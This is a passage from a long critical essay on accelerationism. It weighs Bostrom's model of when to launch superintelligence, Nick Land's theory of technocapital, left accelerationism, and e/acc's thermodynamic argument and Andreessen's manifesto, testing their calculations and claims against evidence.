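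His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

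(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Almost nobody proposes never building it. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He therefore goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk a little each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these answers, among others:

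| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| By 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| By 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, there is usually no reason to wait.

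These delays are probably too short, because people in the model die too soon. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to give a life expectancy of 40 years. But the share of people who actually die in a year is about 0.75%, since most people aren't yet old. At 2.5%, more than 200 million people would die every year instead of 62 million. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives eight months. With the real death rate in place of 2.5%, it gives about eleven years. The correct figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still many times longer than eight months.

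Some of the other assumptions Bostrom tests change the results a great deal. If the risk is 50% and safety isn't improving, the best choice is to launch at once when people value every future year equally, but never to launch when they value each year 3% less than the one before. Many of the waits get longer if people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The waits generally get shorter if life would be better after superintelligence.

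The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long, so they should want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He also argues that a society has more reason to move quickly if it gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

### Whose choice it is

Bostrom's paper dismayed some people who had learned from his earlier work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own thinking about AI. His main objection is that the paper does not mention consent. A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had said no. Häggström admits that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban,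 but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

He also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand. This is a guess, and the evidence on what people think of extinction is mixed. In a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked without prompting, but more did when told to consider the long-term consequences.

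In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter said that the paper's choice of ethical view had decided its answer in advance. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, earlier generations should have risked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

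Bostrom replied that he was not defending the view that only existing people matter, and would not adopt it all things considered. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks its implications are worth working out. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, and he states in the paper that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

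Other commenters thought the calculation left out some possible outcomes. One was that AI might let a few powerful people hold everyone else in permanent servitude. This could be worse than death, in which case the worst outcome is worse than Bostrom's model allows. Bostrom's own correction goes the other way, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. Another possibility was that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer, and says it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his argument depends on how many people will die without one.

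### Whether waiting makes AI safer

A delay lowers the risk only if someone uses the time to improve safety. In the first row of Bostrom's table, where safety doesn't improve, waiting only adds deaths. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, which is a milder form of Vinge's claim that a ban only changes who develops the technology first. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on large AI systems, making progress sudden and more dangerous once the pause ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent.

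All of these are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of them is, and several are faults of badly designed pauses. Rushing can also cause delays. In 1999, eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American gene therapy trial. Regulators found serious breaches of the trial's safety rules, and the field lost years while funding and public trust recovered. A disaster with advanced AI, short of extinction, could delay the technology's medical benefits in the same way.

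Bostrom's own advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that it is often best to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In his more detailed model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then by 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If AGI would otherwise be five years away and the starting risk was 20%, the best launch date would be 3.7 years earlier than the default, after a pause of about 16 months.

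That plan requires a developer to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. A developer with a long lead could stop without being overtaken, but Bostrom thinks that nobody clearly leads today and that any lead is only a few months. Rushing through the first stage could make it harder to go slowly in the second if it brings more competitors close to the finish together. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

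## Nick Land's technocapital singularity and the left's answer to it

Nick Land, the British philosopher whom journalists call the father of accelerationism, has argued since the 1990s that markets and machines drive each other forward as one process, technocapital. He expects this process to lead to an intelligence beyond the human and to have no need of people once it does. Bostrom and Andreessen defend speed by pointing to the lives it could save, but Land makes no such promise. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his central project as a three-decade study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits they place on human agency.

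### The Warwick group and its French sources

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and his colleague Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a collective that mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music, drugs and the occult. Its members and associates included the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9. The Ccru coined the word "hyperstition" for fictions that make themselves real. According to Vincent Lê's essay *The No-Human Future* (2026), in the magazine *Aeon*, the group carried on after the university expelled it. Land resigned in the late 1990s, suffered a kind of breakdown and later moved to Shanghai.

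Land started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They argued that capitalism loosens people and things from the places and customs that once held them. A peasant who loses his plot, for example, becomes a worker who can go anywhere, and the plot becomes an asset that anyone can buy. They called this deterritorialization. They then asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or to go further in the market's direction and "accelerate the process".

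Deleuze and Guattari raised the second possibility in a few lines and in the end advised caution. They also thought that capitalism reimposes control on much of what it frees. Land accepted the second possibility without the caution. As Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* explains, he also denied that the process could ever lead beyond capitalism, because in his view capital has absorbed every attempt to make it do so.

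### Markets and machines as one circuit

"Meltdown", from 1994, is Land's best-known text. It is part essay and part cyberpunk story, and it mostly asserts its claims rather than arguing for them. Land gave a plainer version of the idea in 2017 in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which begins with the difference between two kinds of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, correcting any drift from a set temperature. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land thinks modern history is a case of positive feedback between commerce and industry. For example, a cheaper way of making cloth brings in profits and opens new markets, which pay for better machines, which make the cloth cheaper still.

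Land concludes that technology and the economy are barely separable. In *Teleoplexy*, an essay in an anthology published by Urbanomic, he borrows an idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a detour. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but far more afterwards. Making the net is both saving and toolmaking, and Land calls this combined process "techonomic".

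An example from the economist Friedrich Hayek helps explain Land's claim that capital is already a kind of artificial intelligence. Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. The market thus processes information that no single participant has. Hayek thought this was a good reason to leave markets alone, because people would benefit. In *Meltdown*, Land imagines markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence" for themselves, until computers and commerce merge and the process no longer needs human brains. He describes humanity as "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome. In the 2017 essay, he calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process.

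"Meltdown" also contains a timetable, in which the process crosses thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012, just as Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings converge on a fixed date. The starting year and the first gap determine all the other dates, so the regularity is not evidence of anything. Land did stand by at least one of the dates. According to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile based on an interview, he told *The Guardian* in 1995 to expect a really big upheaval in 1996. Nothing close to the dissolution of human society happened in 2012, though an admirer could point out that a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest that year and set off the present boom in AI.

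Land did better on the design of AI. In 1994 many researchers still built expert systems, which follow rules written by people. He dismissed these as caged, and predicted that the breakthrough would come from "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, and that nobody would be able to predict their behaviour. He was largely right on both points, although others, including Good, had backed neural networks before him. His social forecast was less accurate. He told the BBC in 1994 that companies and societies were becoming flat webs that change from the bottom up, but training the most capable models now takes enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford.

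### How his singularity differs from Vinge's and Kurzweil's

| | Vinge | Kurzweil | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accelerates | Intelligence, once it exceeds the human level | Technology, above all computing | Markets and machines together |
| Who benefits | Unclear, perhaps people who enhance themselves | People, who live longer and merge with machines | Nobody, since the process grows only in order to grow |
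| Whether anyone steers | Nobody can stop it, but people may influence how it starts | The trend continues, but people can limit particular dangers | Nobody, and attempts to steer only slow it down |
| Whether humans survive | Perhaps | Yes, in a changed form | No |

Kurzweil and Land both describe a self-reinforcing process that no one designed, but they differ most over who benefits. Kurzweil expects it to bring people health and long life, while Land promises them nothing. Effective accelerationists later borrowed Land's vocabulary for a movement that does promise to improve human welfare.

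Land's claim that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" is less clear than his reputation suggests. Lê reads his philosophy as one of human extinction, but "Meltdown" also describes young people who kill each other for artificial body parts, alter their DNA and grow into their machines. If those are the survivors, Land's future resembles Kurzweil's merger, except that Kurzweil expects the people who merge to remain themselves. Vinge's view is between theirs, since he doubted that an enhanced person would still be the same person.

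Lê gives the most sympathetic account of why Land doesn't see human extinction as an objection to his theory. He thinks Land's one aim throughout has been to attack the human habit of treating reality as though it revolved around us. Until about 1993, Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would do this. He then decided that capitalism would do it more thoroughly, by producing minds far greater than ours. Lê's account explains Land's tone but doesn't justify his conclusion. Even if the universe is indifferent to people, they can still have good reason to prefer their own survival.

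### Whether capital acts

Vinge thought competition between companies, armies and states would drive the race to superintelligence. Land thinks these competitors are parts of a larger process with a direction of its own. If this larger process is more than a figure of speech, it ought to explain something that competition alone does not.

The best defence of Land starts from *teleonomy*, a term he uses in "Meltdown". Biologists use it for behaviour that looks purposeful because natural selection has shaped it. A virus has no plans, but asking what would help it spread is a quick way to predict how it will evolve. The same may be true of capital. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half the income, so the second fortune grows by 2.5% a year. After a century the first owner is 11 times as rich as the second, and after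 two centuries more than 120 times as rich. Most of the wealth ends up with whoever acts as though growth were an end in itself, whether or not anybody believes it is.

The same sorting affects managers. A chief executive who refuses to automate may lose customers and then lose the job to someone who will. Land says in "Meltdown" that investors, too, make money only by obeying the rule of maximum profit. This is why removing one person or company often changes little.

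The circuit may not need human customers either. In 1937 von Neumann published a model of an economy that grows as fast as it can. Workers in the model consume only the necessities that keep them working, which count as a cost of production, and everything else is reinvested. The equations still work if the workers are replaced with machines that need only electricity and spare parts, so the idea of an economy that grows without benefiting anyone is at least coherent.

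But this defence consists only of competition, selection and reinvestment. Economists have used selection to explain the behaviour of firms since Armen Alchian did so in 1950, without supposing that capital is an agent. Unlike a crowd of competitors, an agent can accept a loss in one place for a larger gain elsewhere. In 1968 trawlers from many countries caught more than 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and within ten years the catch had fallen by about four fifths. Competition predicts this collapse, but the theory that capital is an agent doesn't, because a single agent that wanted its capital to grow would have left enough fish to breed.

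Land comes close to admitting this in "Meltdown," where he writes that each part of the system encourages as much spending as possible, while the system as a whole requires restraint. He calls this contradiction schizophrenia but doesn't say what would impose the restraint.

Land also believes that competition leads to machine intelligence and away from people. Selection by profit doesn't guarantee that, because it favours whatever is profitable, which has included cigarettes and beachfront property as well as computer chips. People also own the economy, and better machines don't automatically take that ownership from them. A machine can't own shares under present law, and the owners can spend the profits, give them away or vote to tax them. Land would reply that owners who spend their profits fall behind those who reinvest them, as in the example of the two fortunes. That is true as long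 as nothing interrupts the compounding, but over two centuries heirs, taxes and wars usually do. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's concept of capital, credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism but finds contradictions that cast doubt on capital's supposed separation from human subjects.

Philosophers once sympathetic to accelerationism have raised other objections, which Alex Williams collected in e-flux, an art journal, in 2013. Reza Negarestani argued that Land's singularity rests on computation, which proceeds in separate steps and rounds off its measurements, whereas nature is continuous and tiny differences can grow into large ones. Computers do work this way, but that doesn't show they can't become more intelligent than people, who can't measure nature exactly either. Ray Brassier's objection is harder to answer. If thought is only one more material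 process, as Land holds, it is unclear what makes a theory correct rather than merely exciting, and that includes Land's own theory. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that Land's position immunises itself against reasons. The charge is fair to some of his writing. In a 1993 essay he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, and it's hard to think of an event that would count against that.

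Which of the two accounts is right matters for policy. If competition drives the process, treaties, taxes and rules that bind all the competitors might change its course, as they sometimes have with weapons and fisheries. If capital is a single agent that treats every such measure as an obstacle, these measures can at best delay the process.

### Democracy as a brake

In "Meltdown" Land called everything that protects people from the process, and so holds it back, the "Human Security System". It included governments, schools and universities. After 2010 he narrowed his target. He became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement against democracy and equality, and in 2012 published a long essay called "The Dark Enlightenment". He took the term "the Cathedral" from Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. It refers to the universities, newspapers and officials who,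 in their view, set the limits of acceptable opinion. In "Re-Accelerationism", a post copied on the website Neon Vagabond, Land describes a decelerator that has grown up beside industrial capitalism and drains its momentum, and he considers it the great work of the left.

Land's argument against democracy follows from his view of capital as a detour, in which people put off consumption for the sake of growth. Politicians who face an election gain votes by handing out benefits now and leaving their successors to pay for them, so he concludes that democracy consumes resources that would otherwise have been invested.

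Some democracies do borrow too much and build too little. But if democracy were mainly a brake, countries should grow more slowly after adopting it. In the best-known study of the question, Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. States have also sped up the circuit between technology and capital. In the early 1960s the American government bought most of the integrated circuits the new industry produced, for missiles and the moon programme, at prices few private customers would have paid.

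*Compact*'s profile of Land stresses the continuity in his politics, despite what looks like a sharp later turn to the right. In both the 1990s and the 2010s he wanted to free runaway capitalism from its restraints, and only his view of who was restraining it changed.

Events have not followed Land's theory of the brake. In the 2010s he and other neoreactionaries had given up on elections and hoped for "exit", an escape to new cities, colonies at sea or, in Land's case, China. A coalition much like theirs then came close to power through an election. Land told *Compact* that Donald Trump's return to office had made him rethink his ideas, and that he couldn't pretend to have foreseen it.

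### The name and the manifesto of the left

The British critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its name in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), as a criticism. Land had not used the name for his own philosophy in the 1990s. Noys was writing about French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Deleuze, Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Marx had said that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. As Noys read them, the French thinkers replied that one should crash through the barrier by making capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better". According to Lê, Noys first linked Land to accelerationism in a second book, in 2014.

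Marx had already stated the principle in 1848, in a speech that Land likes to quote. He said that he favoured free trade because it broke up old nations, pushed the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme and so hastened the revolution. Marx saw the worsening as a means to something better, a goal that Land dropped.

Williams and Nick Srnicek tried to restore it. In May 2013 the website Critical Legal Thinking published their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, which calls for "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". (Neoliberalism is their term for the free-market policies that have prevailed since about 1980.) They wrote for a left that had just watched governments rescue the banks after the 2008 crash and had, in their opinion, retreated into local projects and protest camps. They wanted to keep the computers, supply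 chains and automated factories that capitalism had built and put them to collective use.

To do this they had to separate two things that Land treats as one. Williams writes in his *e-flux* article that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In physics, a car that holds a steady 100 miles an hour in a straight line isn't accelerating, but a car that turns a corner is, even at a constant speed. Williams and Srnicek use this distinction as a metaphor for capitalism, which produces new telephones at great speed but always in the same direction, towards profit. Acceleration in their sense includes the ability to steer. They recall that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected his grandchildren to work three hours a day. Technology has since raised output more than enough to allow much shorter hours, yet most people in rich countries still work full time.

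Their example of a different direction was Cybersyn, a network of telex machines that sent production figures from Chile's nationalised factories to a central computer. Chile's socialist government and the British consultant Stafford Beer built it between 1971 and 1973. It helped the government keep supplies moving during a lorry owners' strike in October 1972. A military coup ended the project eleven months later, before anyone could find out whether it could help run an economy for long.

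Land answered in his 2017 essay that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is wholly artificial. He argued that anything able to keep acceleration going is capital by nature, so a left accelerationism can't succeed. But this makes him right only by definition. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 without private investors, and if that too was capital, the word no longer means what the left wants to abolish. Later Soviet history supports Land better than his definition does. The Soviet economy was good at a few enormous projects but fell far behind in computers, where progress depended on thousands of firms trying things and going bankrupt. Williams and Srnicek needed to show that planners could replace this trial and error, and one unfinished network in Chile isn't enough evidence.

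Williams also claimed in 2013 that capitalism, which Land saw as the engine of innovation, had "run dry" and could offer little more than slightly better consumer gadgets. That now looks wrong, because private companies have since built machines that write software and prove theorems. His political complaint that companies, rather than the public, choose the direction of technology is stronger now than it was then.

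Others on the left thought the whole strategy was mistaken. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts the manifesto with the work of the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who argues that acceleration only increases the power of capital. He recommends withdrawing from the race into irony, art and a kind of therapy. This would spare people some exhaustion, but it would not stop the circuit Land describes.

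The movement did not last. Srnicek and Williams largely dropped the word accelerationism from their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, in which they called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. Two years later, Land remarked that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism and that a younger group of "unconditional" accelerationists had replaced it. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, agrees that few of the left's accelerationists remain. He now defines accelerationism as embracing technology and abstract thinking to break through to a *postcapitalist* future, a definition that excludes Land.

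### Land's standing in 2026

Land is now better known than at any time since the 1990s. In the autumn of 2025 a guest on Tucker Carlson's talk show presented him as the occult inspiration of the AI industry, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz discussed him on its podcast *Monitoring the Situation* (2025). The art magazine *Spike* described that season's investment boom as Land's vision come true, with capital in the form of AI running unchecked. In June 2026 Lê complained in *Aeon* that the two groups who now call themselves accelerationists, white supremacist terrorists and technology investors, both misunderstand Land. The terrorists want to restore a lost order and the investors want machines that serve humanity, but Land believes in neither goal.

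When *Compact* asked Land how much influence he had in Silicon Valley, he said that he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He added that the question reversed cause and effect. In his view, he and the engineers were both responding to something coming from the future, so the engineers weren't getting their ideas from him.

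## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which took over Land's vocabulary, began in 2022 among anonymous accounts on Twitter. Its two leading writers called themselves Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and bayeslord. They were still anonymous in March 2023, when they debated AI safety on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). That December, Beff Jezos was publicly identified as Guillaume Verdon. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes Verdon as a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Verdon then founded Extropic, which designs computer chips based on the physics of heat.

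Verdon told the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, that when he arrived in the San Francisco area, every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab", preoccupied with the danger of its own product. He said he wanted a counterweight to this view.

### The argument from thermodynamics

In July 2022 the two published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that they described as quickly put together. They credited an earlier post by another anonymous writer, Swarthy, but theirs was the text that tried to derive the movement from physics. The derivation has five steps:

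1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more. Life began this way.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution is a special case of this, since better replicators capture more energy. Intelligence is a faster version, because it finds useful patterns within a lifetime.
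4. Companies and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
5. People should speed the process up and bring forward its limit, the technocapital singularity.

Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe". They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect that intelligence must move to other materials before it can spread to the stars.

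### What England's physics shows

The first two steps come from Jeremy England, a physicist who developed his ideas about the origin of life at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England built on a theorem that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a process that releases 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process run backwards. The ratio grows exponentially with the heat, which is presumably why "exponentially" appears in the notes. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal, and the notes need a comparison with rival processes. A diamond would release heat by turning into graphite, and the graphite would hardly ever turn back. Diamonds still last for billions of years, because the change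 almost never starts.

In 2013 England showed that something that copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ must produce at least k × ln(g/δ) of entropy per copy. For a molecule that copies itself every hour and lasts four years, g/δ is about 35,000 and the minimum is 10.5k. A replicator with more energy available can therefore copy itself faster or last longer, which gives the notes some support. But producing more entropy than the minimum is not an advantage in itself. If two bacteria grow equally fast, the one that wastes less food will usually outcompete the other.

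England's larger hypothesis, which he named dissipative adaptation, is that matter steadily driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed. The evidence is suggestive. In 2017 he and Jordan Horowitz simulated random mixtures of chemicals, which drifted towards rare states that their environment drove unusually strongly. But an arrangement that took a lot of energy to form need not keep using a lot. In 2021 a team that included England found that a swarm of small flapping robots settled into the orderly patterns in which they jostled one another least. Nobody has shown that life began by dissipative adaptation or that it governs stock markets.

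England has also resisted sweeping conclusions drawn from his work. When Dan Brown used England's theory in his novel *Origin* to argue against the existence of God, England replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that Brown couldn't cite him for that.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Understanding the nitrogen cycle gives the doctor no reason to let her die.

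David Hume observed in 1739 that facts cannot establish what ought to be without some value judgement. Thermodynamics also favours decay, such as food rotting, but people don't take that as a reason to speed it up. Verdon and bayeslord must already think life and intelligence are good to single out the tendency towards them as the one to serve. Most people would agree that they are good, but then the physics adds nothing to the argument, and people who value life may reasonably ask whose life and what kind. The biologist T. H. Huxley, one of Darwin's leading public defenders, concluded in 1893 that ethical progress meant combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

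Verdon answers that everyone's morality rests on some starting assumption, and that the laws of physics are the least arbitrary one. On Manifold he contrasted this with the kind of utilitarianism that aims at more pleasure and less suffering, which he associates with effective altruism. He regards pain as a noisy signal that an organism may not survive, and would rather measure survival directly. He also thinks that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs. That objection is old and respectable, but the rest of his argument is weaker, because pain matters to the person who has it even when it signals nothing useful. A dying patient should get morphine, for example, even though she has no chance of surviving with or without it.

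Verdon's measure of a good future has also shifted. In 2022 the best futures were those that turned the most free energy into entropy, whereas in 2026 he spoke of capturing energy in order to persist, and of maximising how long civilisation holds together. Something can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Cyanobacteria have persisted for more than two billion years on very little power, and a forest fire releases in days the energy that trees took decades to store. Verdon doesn't apply either measure consistently. He said he would rather die than let a totalitarian world government control everyone through a single AI. He argued that such a world would be less able to deflect an asteroid, but his horror of it plainly doesn't depend on that risk.

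For practical purposes he uses the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. Verdon advises young people to do whatever will most help civilisation to climb it. In Carl Sagan's version, the score is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and scores 0.73. Each tenfold increase adds 0.1, whether the power runs hospitals or prison camps.

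### Variance and ruin

In the notes, Verdon and bayeslord base their case for markets less on thermodynamics than on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Under this theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. If half the members of a population leave 1 offspring each and half leave 1.2, the average is 1.1. The second type is more common in the next generation, so the average rises to about 1.109. If every member had left 1.1, selection would not have raised the average. Verdon and bayeslord infer that societies should let people try many things at once, and that central regulators, who understand a chaotic system only crudely, will suppress the variety that progress needs.

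This is a reasonable argument against a planned economy, and Hayek made much the same case without appealing to biology. It applies less to particular rules. The American government didn't need a model of the whole economy to take lead out of petrol, and the lead in American children's blood has since fallen by more than 90%.

Hsu raised the objection that AI's critics would welcome variety if they could rule out the outcomes in which everybody dies. Verdon replied that nobody can remove only those outcomes, because great inventions also come from extreme events. Yet venture capital, which he holds up as a model, limits losses while keeping the extreme gains. An investor in a startup can lose no more than the stake but may gain a hundredfold. High variance is profitable because losses are limited, and selection can correct failures only if somebody survives them. Neither condition holds for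 a gamble that can destroy a civilisation. If such a gamble tripled the civilisation's wealth nine times in ten and destroyed it otherwise, expected wealth would grow 2.7-fold each round, but the chance of surviving twenty rounds would be 12%.

Verdon could fairly answer that standing still is also risky, and he says that rigid systems fail when their environment changes. His slogan for this is "accelerate or die". He also means it literally, since he expects people who embrace technology to pass on more of their genes and ideas, and people who fear it to die out. Hsu joked that those who disliked the future could join the Amish, a Christian community that restricts modern technology. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, while birth rates in most technologically advanced countries have fallen below replacement. By Verdon's Darwinian standard, the Amish are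 doing far better than San Francisco, although they rely on a modern country for defence and hospitals, so they don't prove that everyone could live that way.

### Whether conscious minds would win

Most people would see a universe of clever but unfeeling machines as a poor successor to humanity. Verdon and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about such "zombie" intelligence, because conscious minds would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over it. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. They give no evidence for either claim.

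Competition favours systems that do more and cost less to run. Conscious minds have an advantage if consciousness does something useful that nothing else can do as cheaply. If it is a by-product, or one method among several, they have no advantage and may lose to machines that do the same work for less. Psychologists have found some evidence for each possibility. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can point to objects they say they can't see, so a good deal of skilled behaviour doesn't need awareness. But people seem to need awareness to learn some connections, such as one between two events separated by a gap in time. Even if consciousness was useful in animal evolution, engineers may find another way to do the same work, as they did when they built aircraft that don't flap their wings.

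In 2004, Bostrom had described the opposite outcome, in which competition would gradually replace conscious beings with more efficient ones that had no inner life. He later compared the result to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows which view is right, and a mistake would mean losing everything that makes the future worth having.

They also reply that the worry is parochial. They write that people will one day look back on attachment to the human form as people now look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots, humans would never have existed. But astronomers gave up the belief about the Sun because it was false. Wanting one's children to live is a desire, so no measurement could refute it.

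### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) brought the movement its largest audience. It is an essay of about 5,000 words in which most paragraphs begin "We believe". Marc Andreessen co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms. The essay ends with a list of "patron saints" in place of references. The list starts with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and later names Kurzweil, Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and went on to help write the founding programme of Italian fascism. Andreessen paraphrases the Futurist manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

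Andreessen takes the "techno-capital machine" from Land, but he describes it as an engine of abundance and doesn't mention that Land expected it to discard people. He seems to have this in mind, though, because he insists that the machine "is not anti-human" and works for us.

Andreessen bases that reassurance on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. He says it guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Suppose a machine that costs a dollar an hour can check 100 invoices or write ten reports an hour, and a person can check 20 invoices or write one report. The person is worse at both but less so at invoices, so there is still work for the person to do. But no employer will pay more than 20 cents an hour for it, because a machine can check 20 invoices for that. Ricardo's principle guarantees that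 both sides can gain from trade, but not that the wage will be enough to live on. Wages could stay high if chips and electricity remained so scarce that machine time was too valuable to spend on invoices, and machines have mostly raised wages for three centuries, as Andreessen says. He and Land disagree about whether that will continue when machines can do everything.

Andreessen takes the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil, who offered it as a description of how technology develops. But Andreessen defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". A law of nature would hold without anyone's help, so the charitable reading is that this law describes what happens as long as people keep investing, and that they might stop. In that case it works like a target, as Moore's law did for the chip industry, and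 people need a reason to pursue it. Andreessen's reason is that growth has made people healthier and richer, and that everything good follows from it.

The evidence largely supports Andreessen's claims about the past, but his plans for the future are less careful. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold, and he thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. Even with the current 8.3 billion people, a thousand times that rate would total about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than two fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. If it came from nuclear power, which Andreessen favours, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 30°C on a simple estimate. People would have to use most of that energy away from Earth.

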